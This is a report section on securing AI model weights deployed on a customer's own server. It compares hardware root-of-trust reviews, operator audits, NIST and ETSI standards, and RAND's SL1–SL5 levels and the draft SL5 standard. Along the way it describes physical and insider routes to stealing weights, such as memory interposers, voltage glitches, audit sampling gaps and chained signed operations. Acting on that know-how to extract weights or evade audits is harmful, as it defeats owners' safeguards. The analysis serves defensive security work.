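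The consultants were less satisfied with the defences against glitches. Caliptra's software added random delays and checked that important functions had actually run, but these protections did not cover some critical functions or reads from memory. A thief who has the chip for weeks can keep trying, so Kisliakov and colleagues recommend defences in the hardware, such as fast sensors that detect abnormal voltage.

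A FIPS 140-3 certificate for a closed product gives outsiders much less information, because the laboratory's report and the source code stay private. With this review, the developer can read why a flaw mattered, check the repair, and see what the work did not fully cover. The circuit logic was not formally in scope, although the consultants looked at parts of it. They also lacked time to examine all of the hundreds of code blocks in which the programmers had switched off some of Rust's safety checks.

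A public repository lets people review a chip's design, but not inspect the finished chip. *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a page from the test company Keysight, says manufacturers must complete a trademark audit before they can claim to use Caliptra. A completed audit is some evidence that a product follows the open design, but the developer still has to trust the factory that made the chip and installed its secret.

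Open code also does not guarantee that an approved hash describes the running firmware. NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) records a flaw in newer Caliptra ROMs that let an attacker change firmware after Caliptra had checked it, while attestation kept reporting the original hash. The attacker first had to take over another controller on the chip. The flaw resembles the one from 2023 but is harder to repair in chips already sold, because nobody can rewrite their ROM. Ruiloba Portilla's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason to keep a root of trust as small and simple as possible.

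### The Confidential Computing Consortium and the Trusted Computing Group

The Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation group of chip makers, cloud companies and software firms, supplies some of the vocabulary and technology for these reviews. It wrote the widely used definition of confidential computing, which requires a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). It also hosts open-source projects such as Veraison, which provides software for building attestation verifiers. According to IOActive, S.A.F.E. reviewers compare TEEs with the consortium's evolving standards, but the consortium does not certify that products resist theft.

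The Trusted Computing Group writes the specifications for DICE and for Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). It also has test suites that check whether a TPM follows the specification, but a TPM could pass them and still reveal its keys to someone with a probe.

For TPMs, the group also runs a certification programme that combines those tests with a security evaluation. The group's Common Criteria profile covers physical tampering and requires AVA_VAN.4, the grade for resistance to attackers with Moderate potential. Certification against that profile is good evidence that a TPM's own keys are hard to steal. It doesn't cover the model's weights, which never enter the TPM, and neither organisation certifies a server's resistance to weight theft.

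Some of the group's work is also less open than Caliptra's. Kisliakov and colleagues had to review part of Caliptra against an outdated specification because only the group's members could read its latest draft.

### Who pays and who decides what to publish

The device maker pays for a S.A.F.E. review and chooses the reviewer, so a reviewer known for harsh reports might lose business to a more lenient one. Vendors also pay the laboratories in FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria, but a separate validation or certification body examines each result. OCP's main safeguard is its control over who may review devices.

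A technical committee judges candidate reviewers largely on sample reports, including how well the reports justify a conclusion that no vulnerability exists. New reviewers get a one-year trial, and later approvals last one to three years. OCP can withdraw approval at any time, for instance if a reviewer loses control of its signing key or endorses firmware that contains hard-coded credentials. A company may not review a firm that controls it, and reviewers may not have ties to sellers of exploits. According to Kondziela and colleagues, reviewers can refuse to issue a short report if the maker withholds information.

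These rules should exclude incompetent reviewers and obvious conflicts of interest, but reviewers will still want to keep their clients. Publishing reviews under the reviewer's signature helps, because the reviewing company could be embarrassed if someone later finds a flaw it missed.

The maker also decides whether to publish the results, and can delay publishing serious findings, typically for up to 90 days. A missing report may therefore mean that nobody reviewed the device or that the review went badly. To address this, OCP withholds its endorsement unless the maker publishes the report. Makers can share unpublished findings with cloud customers under a non-disclosure agreement.

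That answer suits a cloud company that buys thousands of devices. In the running example, the customer is the suspected thief and also buys the server, so it has more influence over the hardware maker than the developer does. The developer can still make reviewed hardware a condition of the licence and ask the maker for the detailed report. OCP expects that report to include the person-days spent, the methods used and any areas the reviewer could not fully test.

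## Audits of an operator's security controls

The organisation that runs a machine room usually demonstrates its security through an audit of its controls, which are the safeguards it commits to, from door locks to password rules. The audit can cover matters that a firmware review cannot, such as who has a key to the room.

Four schemes come up most often in AI contracts. SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer one for managing AI. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for assessing cloud services before federal agencies use them.

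### How an auditor tests a locked door

Suppose the customer in the running example states that only approved staff may enter its machine room, that a manager approves every new badge, and that a badge stops working within a day of its holder leaving the company.

The auditor and the operator first agree which sites, systems and services the audit will cover, and for what period. To check a control such as badge access to a room, the auditor then reads the policy, interviews the people who apply it and visits the room to see that the door has a working badge reader. If the operator issued 300 badges during the year, the auditor might pick 25 and check that a manager's approval is dated before each was issued. The auditor also takes a similar sample of former employees to check whether their badges stopped working on time.

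If two of the 25 badges lack an approval, the auditor records the exceptions and considers whether another control makes up for them. The final report describes the scope, the findings and the auditor's conclusion. The auditor does not normally clone a badge, and does not open the server to look for an interposer.

### What the four schemes produce

Under SOC 2, the organisation describes its system and an accounting firm gives an opinion on it. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The security criteria are compulsory but the confidentiality criteria are optional, so a developer should check that a report includes both. SOC 2 has no certificate or pass mark. A Type 2 report lists each control, the test and the result, so it is unusually informative if read beyond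 the summary. Companies normally share it only under a non-disclosure agreement.

An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001. An accredited certification body examines its documents, then visits to see whether it follows them. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits each year. The organisation chooses its controls after assessing its own risks, and explains in a Statement of Applicability why it left out any of the 93 controls listed in the standard. The certificate gives only a short description of the scope, so a developer should ask for the statement too.

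Auditors can also sample sites. A long-standing rule allows certification bodies to visit about the square root of the number of similar sites. Auditors might therefore visit six of a customer's 36 machine rooms, and the certificate could cover a room that no auditor has entered.

ISO/IEC 42001 works in much the same way but concerns how an organisation develops and uses AI, including who is responsible, where the data comes from, and how the system might affect people. Under one of its 38 controls, the organisation keeps a record of computing resources, which could include the server's location, but none of the controls sets rules for who may enter the room where the server is kept.

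FedRAMP bases its traditional assessments on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls and their enhancements. The cloud provider defines the boundary of its service, and an independent assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the controls within that boundary. The assessor's report lists remaining weaknesses, and a federal agency then decides whether to accept the risk. Since 2025, FedRAMP has also been developing a route called 20x that relies more on automated evidence, which is better suited to checking cloud settings than physical controls such as door locks.

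| Scheme | Main physical-security controls |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Restrict access to facilities and sensitive equipment; keep protecting equipment until nobody can recover its data |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 14 controls, including secure perimeters, entry checks, surveillance, protection of equipment and cables, maintenance and safe disposal |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None of its own |
| FedRAMP | Entry permissions, guards or locks, visitor records, monitoring and inspection for tampering; at the High level, also separate access control for the system itself and a tamper-protection programme |

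These controls mostly concern the room that houses the hardware. The ISO control on cables, for example, covers interception, but an auditor would check conduits and locked cabinets rather than the connections between a processor and its memory. SP 800-53 has an enhancement that covers the hardware itself and calls for anti-tamper technology, but none of NIST's standard baselines includes it, so an organisation has to choose to add it.

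### Why the developer's certificate stops at the customer's door

Suppose the model developer holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report. Both cover its offices, its training systems and the key broker, but not the customer's machine room, which the auditors never visited.

A SOC 2 report lists "complementary user entity controls", the things a customer must do for the developer's own controls to work. For example, the developer's report might state that customers restrict access to the server. The auditor is not required to check whether a given customer does so. A reader who skips that part of the report could mistake the assumption for something the auditor verified.

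ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on assets outside the organisation's premises. It might apply to the developer's weights on a server in the customer's room, even though the server isn't the developer's asset. An auditor could reasonably ask how the developer protects the weights there, and the developer would point to encryption, the key broker's checks and the contract. The auditor could confirm that all three exist without learning whether the customer has fitted an interposer.

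If the developer operates a dedicated server in another company's building, as in NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal, the host company is supplying a service to the developer. The developer's SOC 2 report can either include the host's controls or leave them out, and the auditor is required to test them only if they are included.

In the running example, the customer needs its own audit with the machine room in scope. The developer should check three details in the result:

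- The scope has to include the right address. A certificate for the customer's head office does not cover a factory.
- The period has to include time when the server was there. A report on last year's controls can't cover a server that arrived in March.
- The controls have to cover access to this server, because a shared machine room may admit technicians from several companies.

FedRAMP is of little use here because it assesses cloud services, and the customer is running the model on its own equipment. A federal agency running a model this way would normally assess the server under its own security programme, using many of the SP 800-53 controls that FedRAMP uses.

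### NIST's overlays for AI systems

General audit schemes barely cover AI, and NIST is trying to address this with control overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to one kind of system. The NIST project's name changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change the documents it had already issued.

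Those documents are still at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than writing text, in January 2026. NIST (2026) planned five reports: an overview and separate volumes on predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It intended to release the first two for comment by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The project page listed neither draft in late October, so the series is apparently behind schedule.

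The volume for developers, IR 8605C, is the most relevant to a company that owns model weights, but it has no public draft yet. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 to two other NIST documents, one on secure software development for AI and the other a draft on preventing misuse of powerful models. The customer in the running example would mainly use the volume on generative AI, which also has no public draft.

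NIST's project page lists model weights among the components the overlays will address, but the January outline covers them only indirectly. It recommends giving people and programs the least access they need to a model, and it proposes a control on protecting stored information. It also expands a control against exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, though the explanation focuses on attackers who extract information by using the application rather than those who copy the weights from the server.

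The outline covers physical security even less thoroughly. It proposes two additional controls from the physical and environmental family, automatic voltage regulation and alarms about conditions such as heat, which protect the machine from faults rather than theft.

This is partly because NIST assumes an organisation has already adopted SP 800-53's moderate baseline, which includes locks, visitor records and inspections for tampering. That baseline is sensible for a CV-screening system, one of the outline's two examples, but it is a weak starting point for protecting valuable model weights, because the tamper-protection programme appears only in the high baseline and the outline doesn't add it. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would reconsider it. A separate overlay for SL5, RAND's highest security level for model weights, is designed to resist a much stronger attacker.

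The overlays will be guidance. According to NIST's FAQ, organisations can borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions" as they find useful.

An auditor can test controls from the overlay only after an organisation has adopted them as its own. The auditor's report then covers those controls rather than the whole overlay.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed. It applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of security outcomes, to organisations that use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026.

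NIST's draft AI profile has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the first covers problems that arise when an organisation adds an AI system to its environment, for example when a power grid uses AI to balance loads. The underlying framework includes outcomes for protecting data in storage and in use, and for managing physical access. These can apply to model weights, but an outcome such as "manage physical access" leaves the customer to decide how much protection is enough.

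The profile is not binding, and nobody can be certified against it. But in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that it could become a benchmark for regulators and for plaintiffs who claim that a company was careless. If a developer's weights were stolen from a customer's site, the profile might therefore matter more in a later lawsuit than in preventing the theft.

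### ETSI's requirements for AI computing platforms

*Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026), from the European standards body ETSI, sets requirements for the machine itself. It covers servers in data centres and at edge sites, so it applies to the running example. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and much of the protection a model owner would want is only recommended.

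The platform must keep models confidential in storage and in transit and process them in a secure, isolated environment. Manufacturers must also disable external debugging ports after production. Protecting the connection between the CPU and the AI accelerator is only recommended, and the designer may use encryption, isolation or both. Isolation can stop other software from reading the data, but it doesn't hide the signals from someone who attaches a probe.

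An annex with more detail on confidential computing makes encryption between the CPU and the accelerator optional, depending on the security policy. The whole annex is informative, so a platform can meet the specification without following it. A developer who wants encrypted links has to ask for them separately.

ETSI's most interesting recommendation for weights is hardware-bound decryption, which lets a platform decrypt a model only if it has a designated accelerator. ETSI gives the example of a provider that allows its model to run on particular edge devices. In a 2023 report, ETSI said that platforms "may" support this, so the wording in the 2026 specification is stronger.

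Hardware-bound decryption would stop a customer with a stolen CPU signing key only if the GPU alone can decrypt the model. The recommendation also appears to allow a design that sends the decryption key to the CPU, so anyone assessing a claim to support "hardware-bound decryption" needs to ask where that key goes.

ETSI names theft of weights more directly than the other standards bodies do. The threat analysis in its 2023 report includes a thief who copies a model's parameters from storage or memory, steals the drive, or recovers a model that was not properly erased. It also includes an attacker who gains complete control of the platform physically or by deceiving staff, but the report places defences against that attacker out of scope. ETSI's 2026 specification adopts the threat analysis unchanged but does not require tamper response or resistance to memory probes.

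ETSI (2026) presents the specification as a security baseline. An assessor could check a server against its mandatory ("shall") clauses, but it does not set up a certification scheme or a scale of attack difficulty. Help Net Security's short summary, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, lists hardware-bound decryption among the protections without mentioning that it is optional, which can make the specification look stronger than it is.

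### ETSI's baseline for organisations and the ISO/IEC guidance

ETSI's companion standard for organisations that build and run AI, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. It explicitly covers model weights. Where these could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place", but the standard lets them decide what is proportionate.

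Under the ETSI standard, the customer in the running example is a system operator. It must review how it controls access to models, log user activity and securely delete the relevant data when it retires a system. These duties are written for an operator that wants to keep attackers out. The standard has no provision on physical access to hardware, and it recommends independent security testers but does not require them.

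EN 304 223 is written so that an assessor can check compliance with it, and ETSI describes how in a separate document, TS 104 216. AI Standards Hub expects the standard to make it easier to produce evidence for audits and to set terms for suppliers. A developer could require a customer to follow the standard, but the developer would still have to add its own terms about the machine room.

ISO and the IEC have also been working on ISO/IEC 27090, guidance on security threats to AI systems, which was still a draft in 2025. It covers attacks such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. An organisation can use the guidance when assessing risks for an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, but cannot be certified against it.

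| Document | Status | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Auditable; leads to a report | Not named; may count as confidential information |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certifiable | Not named; covered as information |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable | Its guidance mentions model stealing |
| FedRAMP | Auditable, for cloud services; leads to a government authorisation | Not named; covered as information |
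| NIST overlays | Guidance, in early drafts | The project names weights; the outline covers some forms of extraction |
| Cyber AI Profile | Guidance, in preliminary draft | Falls under general outcomes for protecting data |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Auditable; no certification scheme of its own | Named in the threat analysis it adopts |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Auditable | Requires proportionate protection of confidential weights |
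| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance | Named as a type of attack |

### Whether good procedures stop a skilled thief

Critics object that security audits test procedures rather than resistance to attack. An auditor can establish that every visitor to the machine room signed in, but not how long a server would withstand physical tampering. Some audits do include attacks, such as the penetration tests that FedRAMP has traditionally required for its Moderate and High levels, but these mainly target networks and applications. A machine room could therefore pass an audit with no findings even if its servers were vulnerable to physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

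Defenders of audits reply that most thefts do not need such skill. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that about 60% involved someone making a mistake or being manipulated. Many ways to steal weights are just as mundane, such as using a former technician's badge that still works, copying an unencrypted backup, or logging in with an administrator's password that colleagues share. An audit is a fairly cheap way to find these weaknesses, and fixing them forces a thief to attempt something harder.

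The case for auditing is strong at the developer's own offices and key broker, where management wants to prevent theft. It also holds at the customer's site if the likely thief is a dishonest employee or an intruder. It is much weaker if the customer itself wants to steal the model weights, because the customer writes the procedures, applies them and supplies the auditor's evidence.

Sampling makes such a theft easy to miss. Suppose people enter the machine room 500 times in a year and a technician fits an interposer during one visit. An auditor who examines 25 entries has a 5% chance of picking that one. Even if the technician needed ten visits, the chance of picking at least one would be only about 40%. Any record the auditor did pick would probably look normal, with an authorised technician and an approved work order, because the customer had authorised the visit.

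The developer can make an audit more useful by writing the controls itself. The licence could require numbered seals on the server, a witness from outside the customer's company whenever someone opens the case, and camera recordings that go directly to the developer. It could also let the developer choose the auditor and send them unannounced. The customer might still defeat these measures, but doing so would involve more people and leave more traces. But many customers want the model on their own premises so that outsiders can't see what they do with it, and they may refuse to have a camera in the room.

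## Security levels written for the theft of model weights

An audit checks an operator against the controls it has adopted, so two operators with clean reports may differ greatly in which attackers they could keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) starts instead from the attackers. It lists the ways to steal a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time), estimates who could carry out each one, and describes the defences needed against five classes of attacker. These defences form the security levels SL1 to SL5.

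### Five classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 attack methods. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, ranging from direct contact with a machine to a military takeover. Others include bribing an employee, finding a less secure copy of the weights, and training another model to imitate the original's answers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods.

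The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. RAND generally assigned a defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it counters. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so the defences against them appear only at SL4 or SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical access | Copies of the weights | Confidential computing |
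|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly a cloud provider's guarded data centres | Sensitive data stays on company systems | Not listed |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards admit only authorised people and log visitors | On servers only, never on laptops; the developer blocks or searches for rogue copies | Not listed |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route; regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | A few central locations; at most 20 people can make a copy | Not listed |
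| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A separate room, more guards, and no unapproved devices near the machines | Hardware limits how fast data can leave | A TEE that resists physical attack, when available |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Supervision for everyone who enters; rigorous inspection of devices | A completely isolated network, except for models in production | As at SL4 |

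Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

The feasibility ratings are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed far more about physical attacks and state attackers than about ordinary hacking. The ratings assume the victim is an average technology company with SL1 security. They don't cover attacks by a customer who owns the server and can work on it for months, so they probably understate the physical threat in the running example.

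### Limits on how fast data can leave

The size of large models makes them harder to steal. RAND's example for SL3 is a server that sends researchers at most 400 KB an hour, a rate at which a 1 TB model would take about 285 years to copy out. Because a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the model's real size. Copying a tenth would still take about 28 years. At SL4, hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable has to enforce the limit on every network connection.

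RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

A data transfer limit of 400 KB an hour would give little protection in the customer's machine room, because the customer already has the encrypted model file and needs only the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so it could be sent in about a third of a second. The customer could also replace the cable to get around the limit.

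### Which level a customer's server could reach

RAND considered five settings in which a model needs protection, including on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model. But many of the measures at SL3 and above depend on the model's owner controlling the building and the staff. The answer for the running example therefore depends on who the suspected thief is.

If the customer is honest and the thief is an outsider, a well-run machine room could meet most of SL3's physical requirements. But SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights, which is hard to reconcile with running them on a customer's server unless the server's TEE actually prevents the customer from accessing them.

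SL4 looks unachievable for now. RAND calls for a TEE that resists physical attacks, and TEE.fail showed that current server processors do not resist them. RAND also calls for a key that the TEE generates and never releases, but in NVIDIA's reference design a key broker outside the server holds the key.

Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights covertly. Weights are much harder to protect from the intelligence services of the country where the server is located, because officials there might use state power to enter the room and order the staff to cooperate. A developer that places a server abroad takes on this risk even if it trusts the customer.

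A customer's guards and locks do not protect model weights from the customer. RAND defines each security level by the attackers it stops. SL3 should stop industrial espionage, and a company trying to copy a supplier's model fits RAND's description of that. But a customer with the necessary skill and $1,000 worth of equipment could get past the CPU's TEE, so the server is at SL2 at best against its own operator, however many SL3 measures the customer has installed.

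### The draft standard for SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029. It is a project inside a US nonprofit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart (2025), one of its leaders, described a group of around 40 people in the talk *Security*. Its technical side has since grown to about 100 people, including engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators.

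The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53 that adapts 43 controls in 10 families. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends building on a proven baseline until a standard for AI data centres exists.

The overlay covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. An organisation that met all 43 of the overlay's controls would still not be at SL5, because it would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The think tank IFP also stresses software, because a leading AI company can have billions of lines of code to secure.

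Thiergart and colleagues consider an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of published research, working for years with up to $1 billion. That budget is a million times the cost of the equipment for the TEE.fail attack.

The company first decides which models are capable enough to need this protection and calls them "covered models". They run in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only reviewed and signed programs. Hardware limits how much data can leave, which assumes that the model is much larger than the results people need from it. Anything above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

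All of the network's hardware has to be in a Red Zone, a space built to a subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them.
- Shielding blocks radio signals, and nobody may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Racks that process covered models need their own enclosures, which cut emissions by 100 decibels, or to a ten-billionth of their power.
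- Every entrance has a pair of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.
- Two people with the highest level of vetting must be present at all times, and anyone without it needs a continuous escort.
- Guards have to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

### Hardware outside the secured zone

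The SL5 standard deals with developing, training and using models inside the company, and has no category for a covered model on a customer's server. Any machine with a network path to protected information must be in a Red Zone. New hardware enters only after an inspection, which may include X-rays and electrical tests.

The standard's cable rules do not rely on encryption alone. Traffic between two sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, each validated to at least FIPS Level 3. If the traffic comes from a Weight Enclave, the cable leaving the Red Zone also needs a hardened or alarmed conduit, even though the data is already encrypted. In the running example, by contrast, the customer keeps the whole encrypted model on its own disk and can copy it freely.

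Some defence customers already have rooms built to ICD 705 that could meet the construction rules, but the customers' own staff would still control access to them. To follow the standard, the developer would need its own vetted staff there around the clock. Many customers would probably refuse to host a secure facility run by the developer.

### What SL5 asks of the chips

Even inside a Red Zone, Thiergart and colleagues want the AI accelerator, such as a GPU, to protect the weights by itself. It should block the host computer from accessing the accelerator's memory, encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist tampering. The tamper protection must cover the processor cores and memory, wherever the weights are unencrypted.

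Commercial products do not yet do all of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a CPU TEE to isolate memory and verify code. They cite Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator controls its own memory and the CPU is not trusted. With Ascend-CC, as with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's alternative design, a thief could not get the model key with a stolen CPU key alone.

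A compromised host could also get data out by combining permitted operations, which is called a composition attack. For example, one approved program might copy a block of weights into a temporary area, and another might send the contents of that area over the network. Each program has a valid signature, so checking signatures doesn't prevent the theft. To defend against this, the accelerator could accept operations only in an approved order, or run them as one fixed program that engineers have checked as a whole.

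Chip makers have to design these features into the silicon, so AI companies need to ask for them years before they buy the chips. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. Until they do, the building's security has to make up for the features the chips lack.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's 2026 design is for a secure data centre that only runs models that have finished training. It divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically reach the others. Some links between the parts are data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back.

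RAND's engineers would also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for critical components, including the communication between the parts. They would leave out every feature the data centre doesn't need, which also makes the proofs more manageable.

Moving these measures to the customer's machine room shows how much they owe to the building.

| Measure | In RAND's data centre | In the customer's machine room |
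|---|---|---|
| Separated parts | Contain a software break-in | Still contain it, but the customer can probe the wires between the parts |
| One-way links | Stop a remote attacker from pulling data back through them | The customer can replace or bypass them |
| Formal verification | Rules out the design errors that the proof covers | Still rules them out, but not an attack with a probe or an abnormal voltage |
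| Restricted physical access | Keeps thieves away from the hardware | The customer decides who enters |

The first and third measures would still help against a customer who attacks through software. None of the four would stop a customer with an interposer, so the building provides nearly all of the protection against physical theft.

RAND recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says they are possible today with proven technologies, which seems to conflict with its 2024 view of SL5. The new design does much less, which probably explains part of the difference. The 2024 report also covered training, research and models that serve the public over the internet, while the new design has fixed software and limited connections. RAND still recommends detailed design work and prototypes, so it is confident in the components rather than in a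 finished building.

### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would move much of the building's protection into a device. It would store the weights and run the model inside one tamper-resistant boundary, so that only prompts and answers crossed the boundary. In 2024 RAND recommended developing something similar, equipment like a hardware security module (HSM) with an interface specialised for machine learning.

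In the running example, the developer could load the weights into the module before shipping it. The customer could supply electricity, cooling and prompts without holding a key that decrypts the model. An interposer on the server's memory would record prompts and answers that the customer already has. The customer could still train an imitation on those answers, so the module would not prevent every kind of theft.

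*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports what more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society said the field should work on. The module ranked eighth in importance, and confidential computing ranked fourth.

A module built around GPUs would have the same problems as a sealed GPU server, such as heat, false alarms and repairs. A model too large for one module would also need several modules that exchange data over encrypted links and verify that the others are genuine. It would be more practical to start with a smaller model, like the one in the factory camera.

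### What exists so far

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| SL1 to SL5 | Published in 2024 as guidance |
| SL5 standard | Version 0.1, a preliminary draft |
| SL5 data centre | Mock versions at the prototype stage |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | A published design; RAND recommends building prototypes |
| Accelerators that meet SL5's requirements | Gaps remain in commercial products |
| Secure weight module | A research priority |

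The information on mock data centres comes from *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. According to the same profile, AI companies are involved in the work.

NIST has also published a first draft of SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law-firm alert, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The draft concerns purpose-built AI infrastructure, so it suits the developer's own data centre better than a single server in a customer's building.

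### Who checks a claimed level

RAND describes its levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and it did not set up a body to award them. The levels do include outside tests. At SL2, an accredited organisation must try to break in. At SL3, an elite outside team gets the source code and an employee's login details. At SL4, testers stage attempts to extract the weights. A good report from these testers does not certify that an organisation has reached the level.

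Under the SL5 standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility, although their employer has just paid for the building and wants to use it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. They cite no independent assessment of any developer against SL5, which is unsurprising in a first draft.

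According to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, the SL5 Task Force is developing ways to test security at SL5 through simulated attacks, and is working with NIST and AI companies on voluntary industry standards. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance in Gekker and colleagues' survey. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells such audits. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether their employment had influenced the recommendations.

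Irregular's staff also contributed to RAND's 2024 report and to the SL5 standard, so agreement among the three documents is weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

A developer that says it has reached SL3 should be asked who tested its security, when, and in which of RAND's five settings. It might have SL3 security where it trains its models but much weaker security on a server at a customer's site.

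### Guarded sites or customers' machines

Thiergart and colleagues would keep covered models inside guarded sites, and RAND's data centre does the same. NVIDIA and OPAQUE publish designs for running proprietary models on attested hardware that the customer owns. The dispute is mainly about which models are too valuable or dangerous to run on such hardware.

The number of sites is one reason to keep a model in a few guarded buildings. If each site has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a year, and the sites are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* sites loses them is

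1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

An attacker needs to steal the weights from only one site. If each site independently had a 1% risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft across 100 sites would be about 63%. These figures are illustrative, and real sites are not independent, because a newly published attack on one processor could raise the risk on the same day at every site that uses it.

Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as models become able to automate AI research, more of their value will come from use inside the company than from serving customers. If so, developers might lose relatively little in sales by keeping those models in guarded sites. But this is a forecast, and it would not help a developer whose income depends on customers now.

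The argument for attested customer hardware starts from the fact that most models are not very dangerous. RAND's 2024 report excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, and RAND stresses that its security levels do not determine how much security a model needs. If stealing a model would mainly cost its owner some revenue, SL2 may be enough. A new version may also replace the model within months, which would reduce what a thief gains.

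If developers refuse on-premises customers, those that cannot use a cloud might choose an open-weight model instead. With attested hardware, a thief at least needs a physical attack instead of just copying a file, and that takes skill, preparation and a willingness to break the contract. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step, but they were discussing its general value, not its use on a server owned by the suspected thief.

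The experts also disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some believed SL3's measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, a guarded building doesn't guarantee protection from such an operation either, but it would still keep out the many weaker attackers who could defeat a server in their own machine room.

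On current hardware, a customer's server reaches SL2 at best against its own operator, so the case for guarded sites is stronger for any model whose theft would endanger the public. For most other models, attested hardware seems a reasonable risk if the customer would lose more from being caught stealing the weights than it would gain from having them. Accelerators that resist physical attack and do not depend on the CPU would make customer sites suitable for more valuable models.

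As a compromise, a developer could also run its own guarded site close to the customer. This would satisfy a customer that needs fast answers or wants its data to stay in the country, but not one that refuses to let data leave its own building.

Under the SL5 standard, the company that owns a model decides whether it is a covered model. A developer that sells on-premises licences has a reason to set the threshold high. If it later finds that a model is more dangerous than it thought, it can refuse to release the key again, but it cannot retrieve weights that a customer has already extracted.

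## What laws and government contracts require

RAND's levels and the SL5 standard bind only the companies that adopt them. A few laws now require developers of the most capable models to protect those models or to publish how they do so. The developer in the running example needs to know whether each law specifically mentions theft of weights, whether it covers a server that the customer owns, who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer fails to comply.

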